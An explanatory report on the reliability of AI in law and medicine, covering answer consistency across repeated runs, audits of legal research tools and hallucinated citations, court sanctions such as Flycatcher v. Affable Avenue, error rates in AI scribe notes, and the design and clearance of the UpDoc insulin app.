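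Repeating one prompt many times can make a result look much more certain than it is. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, a study outside medicine and law, researchers asked models to rate humans and AI on various qualities and measured the difference. When they split the repeated answers into two halves, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation averaged only 0.53 between differently worded prompts and was 0.56 between English and Chinese.

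The remedy for rounding differences does not reduce the variation caused by wording. A developer can reduce that variation by having software write the question from the patient's record in a fixed layout, as Yeh and colleagues did. This works for a routine medication review but not for a patient who types a question into a chatbot.

### How much do doctors and judges vary?

Doctors and judges also disagree with one another. In the 500 appeals, one judge in three dissented. Landon and colleagues chose the clinical decisions they tested partly because clinicians are known to handle them differently, but they did not measure how much clinicians differ.

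Some studies measure how well experts agree when they judge written answers. Wang, Tang and colleagues asked five cancer specialists whether models' answers met 411 criteria. The doctors' average agreement with one another was 0.625, where 1 is perfect agreement, and DeepSeek R1's agreement with them was 0.601. Lee cites an earlier study in which experts who rated exercise plans had an agreement score of 0.139, although such scores are also low when the plans are all of similar quality. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared GPT-5 with experts who assessed research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5's answers were about 92% stable over repeated runs, but on several questions it switched between the majority view and that of the one expert who disagreed.

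These figures compare different people, whereas a repeated-run test is more like asking one doctor the same question on different days. Yeh and colleagues come closest to measuring that kind of consistency. One kidney specialist graded 70 items twice, and the two sets of grades had an agreement score of 0.971. But grading with a fixed rubric and an answer key is much easier than deciding on a treatment. None of these studies shows whether a model gives different answers to the same question more often than a doctor or a judge would.

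Why a model's answers differ matters as well as how much they differ. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge who decided a child custody case by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed the judge from office. The legal system accepts that two judges may weigh the arguments differently, but not that the outcome may depend on chance. If a model can give sound reasons for either side, and which side it picks depends on how busy the server is, it is more like the judge with the coin than its written analysis suggests.

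### Consistent errors and hidden doubts

Repeated runs can't detect an error that the model makes every time. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had an open model with 8 billion parameters answer medical exam questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A system that releases answers when enough attempts agree would give all of these wrong answers its highest confidence score.

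One way to find wrong unanimous answers is to search for evidence against each answer and ask the model again. In one study, this changed 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones, so most of the wrong answers did not change. Also checking whether the eight explanations supported one another helped somewhat. When the system released 55% of the unanimous answers, 9% of those were wrong.

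In law, a model can consistently apply the wrong version of a statute, so a lawyer who asked the same question again would probably get the same wrong law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) gave models cases under both the old and the new versions of laws that had changed. All nine set-ups in the main test got more than 70% of the new-law cases right, but fewer than 25% of the old-law ones. The gap persisted in newer models, and more reasoning didn't reliably close it. GPT-5.6 Sol got 40.6% of the old-law cases right with little reasoning and 32.9% with the maximum.

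Forcing a single answer can also hide that a decision is close. Suppose a model whose answers are allowed to vary recommends restarting the blood thinner in 60% of runs and waiting in 40%. If the hospital's software always shows the more common answer, doctors will see only "restart" and won't know that the model often recommended waiting. Landon and colleagues noted that none of their six models' answers mentioned the uncertainty in the cases.

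A developer could instead run the question 20 times in the background and show the doctor how the answers split, with the main reasons on each side. The split would measure how often the model gives each answer, not the chance that either answer is right, and alignment training may already have removed some reasonable alternatives. For the 100 exam questions on which all eight answers were wrong, the doctor would probably see little or no split.

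## Audits of legal AI tools and the court record

Auditors of legal AI tools check answers against the law itself, because asking a model the same question many times does not show whether the cases it cites exist. Judges make the same check when a lawyer files a bad brief. Invented cases are the best-known error in both the audits and the court record, but about two in five court matters on the main public list involve a real authority cited for something it does not support.

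### An audit of tools sold as hallucination-free

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. In late 2023 and early 2024, both companies added chatbots that use retrieval to answer lawyers' questions. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), most of them at Stanford University, tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, which appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025.

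The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions they knew the tools would fail. Eighty were general research questions, including old bar exam questions, 70 depended on a particular court or date, 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put each question to three commercial tools and graded the answers by hand. Another grader marked 48 of the answers again, and the two sets of grades agreed in 85.4% of cases.

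Graders judged separately whether an answer was correct, meaning its statements were true and relevant, and whether it was grounded, meaning its main claims cited sources that supported them. Suppose a lawyer asks whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. A "yes" that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate. A "yes" with no citation is incomplete, and so is a refusal to answer. A "no" counts as a hallucination, and so does a "yes" that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

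| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool all hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but only because Ask Practical Law AI so often gave no usable answer. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate was 46% for Ask Practical Law AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

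LexisNexis's claim about its linked citations was true in a narrow sense, since the links did lead to real documents. But when Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it named a real case. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which is legally impossible. It also presented a company's promise to its users as a court's ruling, when the court had only described the promise.

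The causes of hallucination differed between tools. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those in Westlaw's tool, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. Better retrieval would have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw's tool. Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to cases marked as bad law but left the sentences in place. Such a filter makes the citations look cleaner but removes the lawyer's best clue that the sentence is wrong.

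Magesh and colleagues deliberately made the questions hard, so the rates do not estimate how often a lawyer would meet an error in everyday work. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, so the figures are best read as describing the tools as they were when tested.

### Newer tests

The closest successor is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a benchmark for which law firms supplied 200 US research questions with model answers. In July 2025 the testers gave the questions to three specialised legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Practising lawyers answered the same questions using any resource except generative AI. Graders scored each answer's accuracy, quality of sources and style without knowing who or what had written it. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal tools (80%), but the legal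 tools scored six points higher for their sources. Scores were on average 14 points lower on questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

Incomplete answers were rarer than in the Stanford audit. Midpage failed to answer or lacked the documents for 11 questions, ChatGPT for 8, Counsel Stack for 4 and Alexi for 2. But Vals AI did not count uncited answers as incomplete, and did not report how often a tool invented a case or misused a real one. It also let vendors withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing, so the benchmark cannot show whether the tools in the Stanford audit have improved.

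Other evidence on those tools is anecdotal. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with Westlaw's CoCounsel. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking such tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer can sound reasonable and cite a real case that does not say what the tool claims. These accounts show that the problem persisted after the 2024 versions, but not how common it is.

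Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how often successive ChatGPT models invented legal citations. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version between late 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name and number belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate fell from about 25% in the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% in the best GPT-4o release of 2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1.

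Even a low rate of invented citations matters in a long document. If each of a brief's 20 citations has an independent 1.23% chance of being invented, there is a 22% chance that at least one is. At a rate of 6.57%, that chance is 74%. In practice, errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would lower both figures.

In the same experiment, variety and accuracy improved together from GPT-3.5 to one GPT-4o release. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations each. For the GPT-4o release the median was 105, so it drew on a wider and less famous set of cases, and it invented far fewer. Its citations were harder to verify, though, because less famous cases take longer to check and are more often missing from free databases. Newer models also put more citations in each document.

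### Which errors a lookup can catch

A US case citation tells readers where to find a decision. For example, "908 F.3d 49" means page 49 of volume 908 of a series that prints federal appeals decisions. A program can look up the citation and compare the case name to determine whether the case exists.

| Error | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A lookup in a complete database |
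| The name and the number belong to different cases | A lookup that compares them |
| The quotation is altered or invented | A search of the full text of the opinion |
| The page number is wrong | A search of a text with page numbers, or reading the page |
| The case is real but does not support the claim | Reading the case |
| The answer leaves out a case that matters | Further research, since there is no citation to look up |

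An incomplete answer is safer when the gap is visible, as in a refusal or a sentence without a citation. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested whether models leave such gaps when they should. Each question gives the model a passage from a court opinion that cites a case, and the model must pick from a list the ruling that the case stands for. Demir removed the right ruling from 1,670 of 5,314 lists and added the option "none of these". Six language models picked a wrong ruling in 38% to 86% of those questions. The most cautious alternative, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%, but it wrongly chose "none" in 26% of the questions that still listed the right ruling. Most of the models were cheap and run with little reasoning, so stronger models may do better.

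The reliability of a citation lookup depends on the database it searches. Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 passages with known citation errors and let AI agents search the web and CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions. The passages included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as hallucinated because it treated absence from the database as proof that a citation was fake. GPT-5 searched further and flagged 25%. In Canada, where one free database holds nearly all recent judgments, absence would be much stronger evidence of a fake citation.

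GPT-5 found 84% of the planted errors, including 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated rulings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's own agent software, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of its flags were correct. Half of the passages from briefs contained a planted error, which is probably far more than in real filings, so a court that screened every brief would see a larger share of false alarms.

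Apurv Verma's *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether a model can tell when a citation to a real case does not support the passage citing it. The test took genuine citations from court opinions and briefs and changed either the case or only the page. Fourteen model set-ups received the passage and the text at the new citation. They caught 93% to 100% of the swaps to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page that discussed the right topic, even if it did not support the passage. Telling the models to check for support on the cited page helped, but also made them reject more good citations.

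A wrong page in the right case is often a minor error, so these rates may overstate the danger to a client. But the models' mistake still matters in legal research, because two passages can use the same vocabulary and reach opposite conclusions.

### Trials with law students

An audit tests a tool alone, but in practice a user may correct the tool's errors or miss them. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Graders didn't know which work had been done with GPT-4. The students who used it worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

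Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues repeated the experiment with two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). Upper-level law students completed six assignments with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports 127 students, while *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* from Clio, which now sells Vincent, reports 137 for the version later published in a journal.

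Vincent and o1-preview both improved the quality of the work in four of the six assignments. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), productivity rose by 38% to 140% in five of them. Students using Vincent produced hallucinations at about the same rate as students without AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced new hallucinations. Retrieval therefore improved quality and speed without clearly adding hallucinations, at least for these users and tasks.

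The gain in speed also leaves time for checking. At a 38% gain, a task that took five hours takes about 3.6, which leaves 1.4 hours for reading the cited cases. At 140%, it leaves almost three hours. Magesh and colleagues warned that checking every claim by hand could cancel the efficiency expected from AI. The trial suggests that lawyers can do some checking and still save time, but how much depends on how many citations the tool produces and how long the cases are.

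A trial published in April 2026 tested how students perform after AI is taken away. About 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota took part, according to Midwest Frontier AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early in the work did better later without it, although its guest Schwarcz also discussed the risks of using AI to revise a finished analysis. All three trials used students, and both the tools and their users may behave differently in a busy law office.

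### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

Flycatcher, a toy company, sued a group of sellers in a federal court in New York over its trademarks. In June 2025 the lawyer for one seller, Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking the judge to dismiss the case. Two days later a lawyer for another defendant wrote to tell him that at least 13 of the cited cases did not exist and that eight real ones did not contain the words he had quoted. Affable's lawyer promised to correct the brief but gave no date, and he asked the other lawyer to check a new draft. The other lawyer refused and told the court.

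Judge Katherine Polk Failla wrote in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) that she had ordered Affable's lawyer to explain himself. His response compared legal writing to the work of ancient scribes and included a quotation that he attributed to *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which another New York judge punished two lawyers for filing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The quotation came from a law firm's web article. In August, while awaiting the hearing, he proposed a further brief that cited another nonexistent case. Its citation, 908 F.3d 49, led to a page in the appeal of a criminal conviction. He had already included the case he needed in an earlier letter to the court.

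At the hearing he conceded that 14 of the 60 cases in the first brief were not real. He testified that he had found cases through Google and then reviewed the brief with AI three times, running some of the arguments through the research tool vLex, checking citations with Paxton AI, and finally running the brief "through AI to check again". He suggested that the reviews had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

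Failla did not believe this account. She found that AI had invented the cases and that the lawyer had never verified them. She added that even if his account were true, he would have broken the rules by submitting cases he had not read. Either way, 60 lookups would have been a better check than three reviews by fallible software. He admitted that he could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but said he had not had the time.

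In February 2026 Judge Failla struck out the lawyer's filings and entered a default judgment against his client, Affable, which lost the case without a ruling on its arguments. She considered a lighter penalty but rejected it because he had kept filing false citations after repeated warnings. She wrote that she did not oppose the use of AI in legal research and writing.

In October 2026 the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported him. The claim was for $43,086.59 at $575 an hour, but she cut the fees by 10% because the offender worked alone and had limited means (National Law Review, 2026). The claim, a rough measure of what unverified citations can cost the other side, represents about 73 hours of work, including time spent seeking the money.

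Opposing lawyers do not always notice fabricated quotations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. WisBlawg (2025), a law library blog, reports that the court fined the lawyer $10,000 but awarded the other side no attorney's fees, because its lawyers had not detected the fakes.

WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) reports on a November 2026 decision against a lawyer whose brief cited four invented cases. She also misrepresented the legal significance of seven real cases and lied to a judge about where the cases came from. The court was punishing her for other misconduct as well. A lookup would have exposed the invented cases immediately, but someone had to read the real ones to find the misrepresentations.

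### Why the court record gives no error rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court matters that involve AI hallucinations. It listed 149 in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down* (2025). Demir reports that the total was 2,203 by October 2026, and that 1,264 of those came from 2026. In 933 matters (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

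The number of entries in the database doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and the public have written with AI. Suppose 100,000 filings used AI, 5% contained invented cases, and judges caught a fifth of those. The database would gain 1,000 entries. It would gain the same number if a million filings used AI, 0.2% contained invented cases, and judges caught half, even though the error rate in the first example is 25 times higher.

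The list also leaves out much of what happens, such as fake citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer quietly withdrew. Charlotin includes matters in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The list cannot be used to rank tools either, because most of the decisions do not identify the AI model, as Social Science Space points out. According to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), most entries involve people who represent themselves, and many of them have no access to a commercial database.

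Recent growth is also hard to interpret. The October total includes 939 matters from before 2026, but the list held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Most of the difference must be older matters that Charlotin added later, so the figure for 2026 will probably rise too. Some of the growth may come from greater use of AI, and some from judges who now look for fakes and write about them.

Court records are better evidence than benchmarks of how failures happen. Because a judge can question a lawyer under oath, the Flycatcher opinion documents which checks the lawyer used and which he skipped, and no benchmark records these details.

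### One brief, two kinds of requirement

When lawyers sign a filing in a US federal court, they certify under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they have made a reasonable inquiry into their legal arguments. Based on that inquiry, they must believe that existing law supports those arguments, or that they have a non-frivolous case for extending, changing or reversing it, or for creating new law. The rule therefore allows arguments that no court has yet accepted, which matters because courts change the law partly in response to new arguments.

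The rule does not excuse invented authority in this way. In *Park v. Kim*, a 2024 decision that Failla applied, a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist and are valid. Several states are writing similar duties into their rules. Florida's rules now require filings to verify that cited authorities exist and citations are accurate, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes, and Texas has proposed a similar requirement.

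Suppose a tenant's lawyer wants a court to abandon an old rule that landlords need not repair common stairs. The brief has to state the rule, cite the case that set it, and quote that case exactly. Each of these has one right answer, so variety would be an error. The brief also has to give reasons for abandoning the rule. Perhaps buildings have changed, other states have dropped the rule, or the original court misread an older statute. Here the lawyer benefits from ten different ideas, even if eight are poor.

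One setting for the whole document would serve this brief badly, but a developer can control each part separately:

1. The model proposes many arguments, with prompts that ask for a varied list, and leaves a marked gap wherever it needs an authority.
2. Software searches a case database for each gap. Constrained decoding then lets the model choose only from the cases found or write "no authority found".
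3. Code copies quotations and page numbers from the stored opinion, so the model never types them.
4. A checking model flags citations that may not support their sentences.
5. The lawyer reads every cited case, chooses among the arguments, and decides whether each one is frivolous.

Steps 2 and 3 are hard constraints, as long as the database is accurate. Step 4 is a soft constraint, and Apurv Verma's results indicate how many errors it could miss. The person who signs is still responsible for step 5.

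The checks also need to account for the purpose of each citation. Apurv Verma and three legal analysts sorted citations into those that support a rule, those that trace a case's history, and those that give background or a contrary view. About 70% supported a rule. The tenant's brief cites the case that set the old rule because that case goes against the tenant. A checker that tested whether the case supports the tenant's argument would flag a good citation. It should test whether the case supports the sentence to which the lawyer attached it. The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly proposes evaluating the relation between each important claim and its authority, taking into account the court, the date and the stage of the case.

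This division has drawbacks. If the model may cite only what the search returns, a poor search narrows the arguments, as it narrowed research ideas in earlier experiments. Unsourced factual claims can also appear in the argument section, where the model writes freely. "Most states have now abandoned the rule" sounds like argument, but it is a factual claim that needs a source, and checks that look only at citations can miss it. A developer could have a second model mark every factual sentence in the free parts, though that model would miss some. None of the audits or trials tested a system built this way, so its effect on the number of errors and the range of arguments is unknown.

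## Medical AI in use: clinical notes, a cleared device and a state pilot

Only some of the medical software already in use separates free parts from controlled ones, as the tenant's brief would. An AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the whole clinical note, has no such division. An insulin app that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in December 2025 collects data in conversation but calculates each dose from a plan set by a clinician. In Utah, a chatbot handles prescription renewal requests for a fixed list of drugs.

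### Errors in notes that AI scribes write

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and collected 565 notes. They took 102 of the consultations from existing British and American collections and wrote the other 40 themselves. None of the consultations involved a real patient.

A model searched every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to check. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third broke ties. This left 618 findings, including some duplicates, from 177 notes (31.3%). A physician on the team, who did not know which findings had survived, confirmed 20 of 21 survivors, and an outside clinician confirmed all 12 in a separate sample. But the physician and the clinician also accepted all 13 of the rejected findings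 they saw, so either the panel of models was too strict or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker flags.

The table shows the six largest groups of errors.

| Type of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | The note halved the dose of paracetamol |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | The note called a patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug |
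| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The note kept the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis |
| Invented date | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became a particular calendar date |
| Patient's account written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | The note of a telephone call described a physical examination |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing that the patient still had to book became one done that day |

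In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor relying on that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The scribes often filled gaps with invented details, much as a compulsory dose field forces a model to write a number when the chart gives none. A scribe connected to the patient's record would not have to guess a name or a date. Excluding errors in names and dates, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%.

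The number of errors found depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues rechecked about a fifth of the notes with the same model but a more lenient instruction, and the share of proposed errors the model accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of those notes contained an error, depending on the standard. This makes audits hard to compare. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in four earlier audits, but 23.1% in this one.

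An AI scribe could also look very safe when hallucinations are counted per sentence but unsafe when they are counted per note. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. At that rate, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one, if errors were independent.

### What doctors noticed and what they changed

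*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. The physicians judged 356 of their own notes, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18% of these notes, invented content in 11.5%, and remarks wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%.

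Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. If the sample was typical, the scribe wrote about 400 drafts with errors this serious in two months. About 32% of the notes had some error, almost the same share as in Fox and colleagues' audit. The match is probably a coincidence, because the physicians compared each note with what they would have written, while the panel compared it with a transcript.

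The scribe's vendor also supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, with individual physicians' averages ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%, and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Taylor did not match edits to errors, so we cannot tell from these figures whether physicians corrected the dangerous ones. A physician can correct a tenfold dosing error by changing one word, and may rewrite half a note only to improve its style. A randomised trial of two other scribes, cited by Fox and colleagues, covered 48,349 visits with a scribe, but it too surveyed physicians about errors instead of checking the notes.

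The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the province approved 20 AI scribes for its health services without making accuracy a condition. Each vendor received the same two simulated visits. Nine of the scribes invented content, twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one visit. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score, compared with 30% for its presence in Ontario, and a scribe could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. Vendors also produced the notes on their own premises, so they could have run each recording several times and sent in the best result. Guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had.

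Doctors' own notes contain errors too, and studies disagree about whether doctors or AI scribes write better ones. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five staged visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 30 raters who did not know who had written each note scored the human notes higher in every case. The gap was as large as 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The recordings were demanding; The Hospitalist reports that two featured non-English accents, one had background noise, and one patient spoke through a mask.

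A small outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, found the opposite. Across 18 pairs of notes, the AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, although the AI notes were slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). Clinicians in that trial wrote their notes during ordinary work, so those notes may have been briefer. Both studies used versions of the same rating scale. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of emergency notes in which two raters' scores on that scale had a correlation of only 0.07.

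Notes written by people can also be marked down for invented content, the error that readers associate most with AI. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* compared notes from a vendor's AI scribe with notes that specialists wrote from recordings of the same 97 visits. Fox and colleagues report that raters found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes. The specialists may really have made that many mistakes, or the raters may have counted reasonable inferences as inventions.

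Some of an AI scribe's errors are easy to catch. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a cardiology clinic describes a scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care. The same scribe wrote "continue chemotherapy" after a patient described a history of cancer. A tired reader is more likely to miss the second error because it sounds like something a doctor might say.

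### A conversation around a dose calculator

UpDoc is an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. Unlike a scribe, it does not leave the most dangerous number to generated text. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the design, which works in four steps:

1. Plan: a clinician uses a web portal to set the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them, the blood glucose target, and the response to dangerous readings.
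2. Report: the patient types or speaks glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the doses taken. A component called the Conversation Service handles speech and chat. A glucose meter can also send readings directly.
3. Calculate: software computes the next dose from the clinician's settings.
4. Instruct: the app gives the patient the dose, or tells the patient to eat something sweet, call the clinician or seek urgent care.

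The software that does this has two parts, the Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. The FDA does not state which part does the arithmetic, though the names suggest it is the Clinical Service.

The clearance papers, FDA (2025), list further limits. A dose can change by at most 20% at a time unless the clinician sets another limit. The clinician also decides how often a dose may rise, between every 3 and every 10 days. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This lock is selective release with an exact rule, because the software gives no dose in situations the clinician has not foreseen.

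The weak point is the step that turns speech into data. Suppose a patient takes 20 units of insulin, and the plan adds 2 units whenever the average of three morning readings is above 130. The readings are 90, 100 and 110, which average 100, so the dose should stay the same. If the Conversation Service records the 90 as 190, the average becomes 133 and the dose rises to 22 units. The arithmetic is correct and the change is within the 20% limit, but the patient may end up with dangerously low blood sugar. Lu and colleagues' cancer system had the same weakness. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, also concludes that the main risk is the model extracting the wrong facts. Sending readings directly from a meter avoids the problem.

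### What the clearance rests on

The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The comparison device was d-Nav, another insulin calculator, whose users enter data with a keypad. The evidence for UpDoc came from software tests, security tests, and studies in which patients and clinicians tried out the important tasks. "No clinical testing was performed," according to the company's summary, so the company did not have to show that patients' blood sugar improved. The public documents do not give the number of participants in the user studies or the rate at which the voice and chat interfaces record a wrong value.

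UpDoc's maker may make certain changes without a new application, such as adjusting the default glucose target or adding Spanish and Mandarin. Each change must pass every automated test and keep what the FDA calls "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning the same data and settings always produce the same dose. Data that arrive by a new route must match manually entered values exactly. These requirements are strict, but testers can try only a sample of the ways patients might say a number.

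The phrase "language model" does not appear in the clearance papers or the decision summary, which mention only voice and chat. UpDoc's entry in the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database (2025) classifies it as "Calculator, Drug Dose".

UpDoc (2026) describes the device differently, announcing in June 2026 FDA clearance for the first medical software with "patient-facing large language models". The announcement gives no clearance number, and Innolitics could not tell whether it referred to the December clearance or a newer one. Innolitics also cites a 2024 news report that UpDoc used several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

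Both descriptions could be accurate if the language model only collects data and phrases the replies. The FDA said in the summer of 2026 that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, according to The Insider, a Russian news site that summarised an Associated Press story. That fits the company's claim only if the agency regards UpDoc as a calculator that patients can talk to. The public record supports a cleared insulin calculator with a conversational interface, but it does not confirm what kind of model runs the conversation. The December clearance covers only insulin, not the wider tasks in the announcement, such as arranging laboratory tests.

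UpDoc's announcement also mentions a clinical trial that its founders led at Stanford. According to Innolitics, the trial ran from March 2021 to December 2022 and tested a voice assistant for managing insulin. The trial ended before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it cannot show how well a version of the assistant built on that model works.

### When the generated text is the finding

Two newer products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and First Read, leave much more to the model. Both analyse a chest X-ray and draft a report for a radiologist. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the FDA granted Breakthrough Device designation to Cognita Chest X-Ray in March 2026, and the company Aidoc announced the same designation for First Read in June.

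The designation eases the development and review of devices that might improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious conditions. The FDA can grant it before anyone has shown that a device works well enough to sell, so hospitals should not treat it as clearance or as evidence of accuracy. The FDA has not decided how to test such products, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for ideas.

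With UpDoc, a clumsy sentence in the conversation does not affect the dose unless it changes a recorded fact or confuses the patient. In an X-ray report, the sentence is the medical finding. If the image shows a small collapsed lung and the draft reads "no collapsed lung", the error goes directly to the reader, with no formula in between. A developer could reduce the risk by having the model mark each item on a checklist as present, absent or unclear, and having code write the sentences. This would make the reports uniform and easier to check, but the model could still mark an item wrongly, and the checklist would have no place for an unusual finding that a good radiologist would describe in words.

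A draft X-ray report is easier to check than a scribe's note in one respect, because the radiologist can look at the image again, while a doctor who reviews a note at the end of the day may have only a memory of the conversation. The image helps only if the radiologist studies it before reading the draft or is willing to disagree with the draft.

### Utah's chatbot for prescription renewals

Utah has waived some of its laws so that the company Doctronic can use a chatbot to renew prescriptions. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes the process. The patient confirms their identity on a website, the chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history, and the system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to a doctor at Doctronic's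 own telehealth service. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) requires the chatbot to tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI before it discusses the prescription.

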